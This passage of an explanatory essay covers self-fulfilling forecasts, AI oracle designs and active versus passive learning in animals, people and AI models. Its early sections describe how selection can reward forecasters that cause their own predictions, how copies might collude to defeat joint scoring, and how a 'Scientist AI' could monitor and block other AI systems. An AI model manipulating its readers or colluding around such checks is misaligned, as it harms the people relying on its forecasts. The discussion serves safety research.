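The left side is the dishonesty of the report. On the right, f′ measures how strongly the report influences the event, G′ measures how much the score improves as the event becomes more predictable, and G″ measures how severely the rule penalises inaccuracy. If the report has no influence, f′ is zero and the best report is honest. Under log loss in the bank example, the best report is about 18%, which would make the true probability 29%. This report is closer to the true probability than the best report under squared error.

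The formula also suggests a remedy, a scoring rule that punishes inaccuracy far more severely than it rewards predictability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a rule can bring the best reports as close to self-consistent as one likes when there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited. They also prove that no scoring rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes. Even a perfectly self-consistent forecast can cause harm, because both 10% and 90% are self-consistent in the original bank run.

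### Predict-O-Matic

Whether a real forecaster would exploit its influence depends on its training. Abram Demski explores this in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story he published on LessWrong in 2019. A start-up builds a machine that predicts everything, and an employee worries that it will bring about whatever it predicts.

One reassuring reply is that the learning procedure only moves each forecast towards what happened. It takes no account of what would have happened after a different forecast, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling prophecy to another. Perdomo's distinction makes the reply more precise. A newspaper that publishes the frequency of past runs moves towards a stable forecast. In the original bank-run example, it ends up at 10% if it starts below 50%, and at 90% if it starts higher. The newspaper doesn't choose to cause runs, but its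 forecasts may still keep causing them for years.

The story also suggests how a system could come to exploit its influence without anyone intending it. A prediction market pays people who forecast correctly, so it also pays someone who bets that a politician will die and then kills him. If a large forecaster contains many smaller predictors that gain influence by being right, it may likewise reward those that make their own predictions come true.

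The story isn't evidence about real systems, but the arithmetic above shows that selection can have this effect. Suppose a company tests many versions of its forecaster, each in a different town with its own bank, and keeps the versions with the lowest average error. If the probability of a run is 20% plus half the forecast, versions that always publish 0% will tend to beat versions that publish the calibrated forecast of 40%. No version needs a plan or any understanding of banks. The company's selection compares the effects of different forecasts, which the newspaper's retraining never did.

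### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove this incentive in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Before anyone can read a forecast, a random device occasionally erases it. The system is scored only on erased forecasts, once the outcome is known, and receives a fixed reward for the others. A forecast that nobody reads can't influence people, so the system's best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

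The system then has no reason to manipulate its readers, but its forecasts may be wrong whenever people read them. Suppose the probability of a run is 30% when no forecast appears. The system reports 30%, which reassures depositors and lowers the true probability to 10%, a harmless error. But if the probability without a forecast is 60%, the system reports 60% and the warning raises the probability to 90%, even though the system has no incentive to cause a run.

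Scores are also rare. If the device erases one daily forecast in a thousand, the system receives a score about once every three years. Erasing more forecasts would speed up learning, but people would lose more that they wanted. The method also fails if the outcome depends on other forecasts that people do read, such as those from an identical system at another newspaper.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests having two forecasters compete when a decision-maker asks what would follow from each of several options. Each forecaster's score depends on how much better it does than the other. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable option would make the task easier for both, so neither would gain an advantage. The method requires forecasters that are about equally well informed and do not collude, and collusion may be difficult to prevent if they are copies of one system.

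### The Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue for a powerful system that only forecasts. One part of their proposed "Scientist AI" generates theories that would explain the available observations, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They want it to have no goals of its own and to affect the world only through its answers. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

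Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid the incentives in Demski's story by training the system to match the probabilities that Bayesian reasoning gives for its data, rather than to produce a particular effect on its users. For a well-defined question, each of those probabilities has one correct value, so the system should have no room to choose between answers.

In the bank run example, "How probable is a run?" is not well-defined if the system's answer will appear in the newspaper, because it then has two correct answers. "How probable is a run if the newspaper publishes 10%?" has only one, as does the same question about 90%. A person can ask both questions and then decide what to publish, which leaves the decision with somebody who cares about the depositors. But both questions are about interventions, so if the newspaper has never published a high forecast, the records may not show how depositors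 would react to one, and no convergence theorem guarantees that the system's answer is right.

In Bengio and colleagues' proposal, people would still run experiments, and the system would help design them by estimating the expected information from each proposed experiment, which is in effect Lindley's measure. People would choose which experiment to run, and the results would become new data for the system.

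The ranking is an output that affects what data the system later receives. If the designers rewarded the system for forecasting all later data accurately, it would do best by recommending experiments with predictable results. The ranking avoids this problem only if the system calculates it from its present probabilities and later accuracy plays no part in training the ranking. Someone must also decide which experiments are too dangerous to run.

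A more general objection is that such systems may not stay passive for long. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which choose their own data and actions will learn faster and earn more than systems that only advise, so their owners will be tempted to let them act. The road example supports part of this argument, since choosing where to look reduced 3,000 photographs to ten looks. But a person who follows a forecaster's ranking gets the same reduction, and loses only the time spent reading and carrying out each recommendation. An hour's delay hardly matters in an experiment that takes a month, but in a search with a million quick steps, waiting for a person at every step would make the method useless, and the pressure to remove the person would be much stronger.

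## Controlled experiments with people, animals and trained models

If a student who picks her own questions learns more than one who gets questions at random, she may have picked better questions, or the act of picking may have helped her learn. Psychologists separate these explanations with a yoked design, in which one learner chooses or causes the data and a partner receives the same data. Any difference in how much they learn must then come from something other than the data.

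An ideal forecaster would do exactly as well as the learner it was yoked to. Let θ stand for the hypotheses, cₜ for the choice at step t, yₜ for its result, and hₜ for everything both partners have seen before that step. The partner who receives the data updates by

$$P(\theta\mid c_{1:n},y_{1:n})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(c_t\mid h_t,\theta)\,P(y_t\mid \theta,c_t,h_t)$$

If the chooser bases her choices only on what both partners have seen, or on chance, the factor P(cₜ | hₜ, θ) is the same for every hypothesis and cancels out. Partners who started with the same probabilities then end with the same ones. For example, ten well-chosen looks along the road from gravel to tarmac locate the boundary to within a metre, both for the person who chose them and for a passenger who saw where she looked. If the chooser knew something in advance, like the expert who knew which box held the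 prize, an ideal partner could also learn from her choices.

Real learners often do worse than the partner who made the choices. If both started with the same beliefs, the learner either didn't receive all the information the chooser had or couldn't make full use of it.

### Kittens in a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known yoked experiment in 1963 as *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day inside a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of a pivoting bar, while its partner rode in a gondola at the other end. The bar moved the gondola whenever the first kitten moved, so both saw much the same thing.

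Held and Hein then tested what the kittens could do by sight. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it stretched out its paws in time, and checked whether it blinked at an approaching object. They also placed it on a visual cliff, a glass-covered platform with a shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens passed these tests and always stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens did not reach out or blink as normal kittens do, and they chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. The passive kittens behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room.

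The passive kittens had less information than the active ones, so this result is weaker evidence against passive learning than it seems. An active kitten's brain sent commands to its legs and then received the resulting views. Its partner received similar views without having sent the matching commands. Held attributed the result to this link between commands and views, not to freedom of choice. Similarly, a forecaster that sees only Ashley's pictures cannot always tell what her own movements caused.

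Held's experiments with adults support that reading. In 1961, he and Joseph Bossom had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around learned to correct for the shift, while those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. In a later experiment by Held and another colleague, people who controlled the wheelchair themselves didn't adapt either. They chose where to go but didn't get the views that walking normally produces.

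Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Several found no significant difference between active and passive movement when people adapted to prisms, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues proposed that the passive kittens had simply paid less attention. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side of the cliff from the deep side, although they never walked through the scene. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not learn to do this.

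A 1970 follow-up by Hein and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it was a passenger. It later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. A generally inattentive or timid animal would have failed with both. But the kitten may have paid less attention during the passive sessions, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out attention as an explanation.

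The tests also measured whether the kittens could use sight to guide their legs, which takes more than predicting the next view. An ideal forecaster doesn't have to learn to control a body, and it uses all the information it receives, however uninteresting. If it receives the walking kitten's motor commands and views, the equation above gives no reason for it to learn less than that kitten.

### People learning what causes what

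Psychologists have run similar comparisons with people learning causal structure. *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports four experiments on a causal chain, in which one variable influences a second and the second influences a third. Some participants only observed the variables, while others could intervene on them. The links were not perfectly reliable, so participants had to judge from many cases. They then chose the causal model most likely to have produced what they saw, and those who had intervened were correct more often.

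The causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect this, but it probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002), observers treated the possible causes as independent of one another and systematically chose the wrong model. Observation alone can refute that model. Suppose A influences B and B influences C, and each variable copies the one before it 80% of the time. A and B then agree in 80% of cases, compared with 50% if they were independent fair coins. After 36 cases, an ideal observer who looked only at A and B would typically reach odds of about 1,000 to 1 against independence. The ideal observer would therefore avoid the mistake made in the experiment, but still couldn't tell this chain from the same chain running backwards.

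Lagnado and Sloman's second and third experiments in 2004 ruled out the idea that people who intervened did better because their data contained more information. Lagnado and Sloman proposed that the advantage came from timing. People who act on a system can assume that their action caused whatever changes next, so they can work out the order of cause and effect without calculating correlations. The fourth experiment supported this explanation.

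A pure forecaster could also receive timing cues. If the record shows who changed what, and when the other variables changed, the forecaster can use the order of events without having acted. Sobel and Sommerville (2010) describe the general finding that adults learn causes better from their own actions than from the same data when they don't know which actions produced the events. Four-year-olds show a similar advantage. Learners who don't know which actions produced the events have a harder problem, whatever their ability, as does anyone reading the experimenter's notebook that omitted which values of X she had set.

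In 2006, David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir found that people learned a causal structure better from data generated by their own interventions than from data generated by someone else's. An observer has not planned the intervention, so they may not be thinking about the question it answers. An ideal forecaster does not have this problem, because it keeps track of every hypothesis and updates them all.

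Choosing the interventions does not always help either. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), Teresa McCormack and colleagues report that children could use their own interventions to identify a causal chain from the age of 6 or 7. Older children chose more informative interventions, and children who did so were more likely to find the right structure. In a second experiment, the children did not select or carry out the interventions, yet they did no worse. But their success no longer depended on how informative the interventions were, so they may have been learning in a different way. An ideal forecaster would have learned more from the more informative interventions in both experiments.

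### Data that suit somebody else's hypothesis

A separate line of research tests the effect of choosing one's own examples in category learning, where nobody intervenes on anything. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) showed people drawings of antennas that varied in size and in the angle of a central line. People had to learn which of two channels each antenna received. Some designed the antennas they wanted to ask about, others saw examples that the experimenters had generated, and a yoked group saw the exact sequence that someone else had selected.

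The experiment compared two kinds of category, as Markant and Gureckis (2010) had in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*. In a rule-based task, one feature determines the category, so all antennas above a certain size might receive Channel 1. In an information-integration task, the category depends on size and angle together, in a way that is hard to put into words. People who selected their own examples learned the simple rules better than people who received examples, including their yoked partners, but they had no such advantage with the harder information-integration categories.

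Markant and Gureckis prefer the explanation that people collect data to test the hypothesis they currently hold, and that these data are less useful to somebody with a different hypothesis. If choosing helped only by making people more alert, it should have helped with both kinds of category.

For example, Maria suspects that size matters, so she asks about antennas of sizes 40, 50 and 60, all with the line at 30 degrees. She learns that only the largest receives Channel 1, and can now look for the boundary between 50 and 60. Her yoked partner Tom suspects that the angle matters. Maria's three examples refute his hypothesis, because antennas with the same angle received different channels. But they seem useless to him at first because the angle never changes, and by the time he notices the refutation and begins to think about size, he may have forgotten which sizes received which channel.

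An ideal forecaster would extract all the information in Maria's examples at once, because it already has "size above 55" among its hypotheses and forgets nothing. Tom struggles because he considers one hypothesis at a time and has a poor memory, so a larger memory or a written list of the examples should help him. This explanation therefore gives a person a good reason to choose her own data, but it doesn't give an ideal forecaster one.

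It also fits a finding about the best order of training. In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of selecting examples and then tested people who did some active and some passive learning. They report that people who received examples first and selected them afterwards learned better than people who did the reverse. A person who knows nothing about antennas has no good hypothesis to test. A few examples she didn't choose may give her one, and she can then select more informative examples.

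Gureckis and Markant (2012) say in their review *Self-Directed Learning* that directing their own learning lets people concentrate on useful information they do not yet have and may help them encode and remember it. These benefits arise because people's attention and memory are limited. The review also says that self-directed learning can expose information that passive observation does not reach. A learner with unlimited powers would still have that benefit, as the locked cellar and the untouched barometer show, but a yoked design cannot measure it because the passive partner receives whatever the active one uncovers.

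Human choosers are also far from ideal. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, studied which items people ask about when learning to sort them into categories. With three categories, an item equally likely to belong to any of them has 1.58 bits of uncertainty, while an item equally likely to belong to either of two, and not the third, has 1 bit. A rule that picks the item with the greatest overall uncertainty would choose the first. People preferred items that settled a question between two categories at a time. So people can gain from choosing even when they don't follow the standard measures, perhaps because a question between two possibilities is easier to keep in mind and learn from.

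### Learning to experiment from records

Trained computer models allow a different test, because researchers can control everything a model has received. They can test whether a system that has only read about experiments could then run useful ones. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, compare this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook.

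One experiment used a small simulated world of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. In each episode, an expert program spent five steps experimenting, setting each variable once to 4 or −4 and observing how the others responded. It then received a target variable and made the intervention that would raise that variable the most. A neural network learned only to predict the expert's actions in recorded episodes. During training it took no actions in the world and received no rewards.

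The training records excluded any causal structure in which D influenced E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two move together. This left 1,277 possible structures. The network then acted in new episodes in which the strongest influences on E ran through D. In one set of tests, changing D itself was the best way to raise E. The network had never seen a change in D raise E, and it had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so it couldn't treat D as interchangeable with the others.

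The network still earned close to the highest possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its final choices with those of an expert and of simpler methods, such as repeating the experiment that had given the target its highest value or picking the variable most correlated with the target. Its choices matched the expert's more often than those of any simpler method. It had apparently learned to use the results of its own experiments, including kinds of results that never occurred in the records.

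The network could also learn to choose which variables to test. In a larger version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a signal indicated which. The expert tested only those five. The network did the same, including for combinations it had never seen the expert test.

This success doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network learned a method for discovering causes from its training records but still had to intervene to learn each new structure. Lampinen and colleagues also trained versions that could only watch the variables before choosing, and versions that had to choose without seeing them at all. Both did much worse than the original, though the versions that could watch did better than those that couldn't.

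The result is consistent with the example of the prize and the frog, where imitating an expert went wrong because that expert used information missing from the records. The expert here experimented in a routine order and based its final choice on the results, which were also available to the network. In the equation for yoked learners, the probability of each choice depended only on the visible history, so imitating the choice did not create false evidence.

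Lampinen and colleagues then made the task more like a video game. An agent saw objects on a screen that differed in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but nobody told it which feature counted. It could change an object's features with a magic wand and test whether picking up the odd one out brought a reward. In a final trial without the wand, it had to use what it had found. The agent learned this strategy from recordings too, but much better when it also had to predict written explanations, such as that the object was "uniquely square".

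In one version, the rewarded object in the recordings was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the recordings did not show which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three, and agents trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations supplied information that the events did not contain, so the agents learned passively from somebody who already knew the answer rather than discovering a cause from correlation alone.

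Their last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, so it is closer to a pure forecaster than most language models in use today. The researchers described the game in words, gave the model four worked examples, and took whichever permitted action the model gave the highest probability as a continuation. The examples covered two of the three features, and the model then had to discover that the third mattered. It could do so only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

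The network generalised less well when the researchers cut the number of causal structures in training from 1,277 to 428, and it did poorly on new structures when they cut it to 195. The causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the experts supplied nearly optimal experiments to copy. Chinchilla did worse when the expert in its examples stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the answer, especially if the examples never included a test of the feature that mattered. Lampinen and colleagues also chose the examples by trying ten sets and keeping the one that worked best on familiar features. They expect systems with active training to develop more robust strategies, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

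An ideal forecaster would need fewer examples than this network, but it would need records that contain the method or enough information to work it out. Imitation would also not give it a reason to experiment. The network explores because the expert explored, and if the expert had always tested too little, the network would have learned to do the same.

### Language models as experimenters

Later studies tested language models that had read far more about experiments than the network had. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models slot-machine problems like the one with five arms. They asked one model to calculate which arm a standard exploration rule recommended and then to pull it. The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even in those cases it pulled the arm with the best record more often than the one the rule recommended.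 Training the models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, led them to explore more.

*BoxingGym* (2025), by Gandhi, Li and colleagues, tested experimental design more directly. A model had to choose observations in simulated scientific problems, and the researchers measured how much information each choice should provide, in effect using Lindley's measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled both to choose good experiments and to build a model of the results. Giving it an explicit statistical model did not reliably help.

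Those models are now old, and their successors are much better at interactive tasks. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player has to find out how the game works by acting in it, infer the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, present all the information at once, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes them as measures of "passive fluid intelligence".

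The technology news site The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software that people had written for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. By November 2026, the best scores had reached the top of the scale. The following figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
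|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 30.16% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 100.00% |

The first three rows show that a model can do very well when it receives all the information and badly when it has to obtain it. Poor exploration does not explain the whole gap, because an agent also has to remember what its experiments showed, and the official set-up in July discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the results of keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead of cutting it off. With these changes, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of one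 game in which no leading model had got past the first in the official set-up.

ARC Prize found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra in September. The model scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, the set-up ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms. It scored 99.9% with features that preserved its earlier reasoning. The results list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which matches the second figure, so the near-perfect November scores probably also come from models with this kind of memory.

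Memory had a large effect on a task that is supposed to require exploration. Solomonoff induction and AIXI have the complete history by definition, so neither would have lost those 37 points. As with Tom and his antennas, the difficulty a model has because it forgets its results is not evidence about idealised agents.

With its earlier reasoning preserved, Astra also needed little exploration. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, but notes that leading models now tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. At least some language models can therefore now explore unfamiliar environments like these.

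The games are still much simpler than science. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals fixed, and it does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. A player who presses a button and sees a door open has usually learned what the button does, whereas a medical researcher may need thousands of patients to detect the effect of a drug. The benchmark also combines exploration with modelling and planning in one score. A yoked version could separate them by giving a second copy of the model a recording of the first copy's exploration and asking it to finish the game.

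Even that version would not show what a pure forecaster can do, because companies now train their leading models by reinforcement as well as to predict text. We can't tell from such a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 whether it explores because exploration earned rewards, as in the study of slot machines, or because it learned from text how people investigate things, as Chinchilla did.
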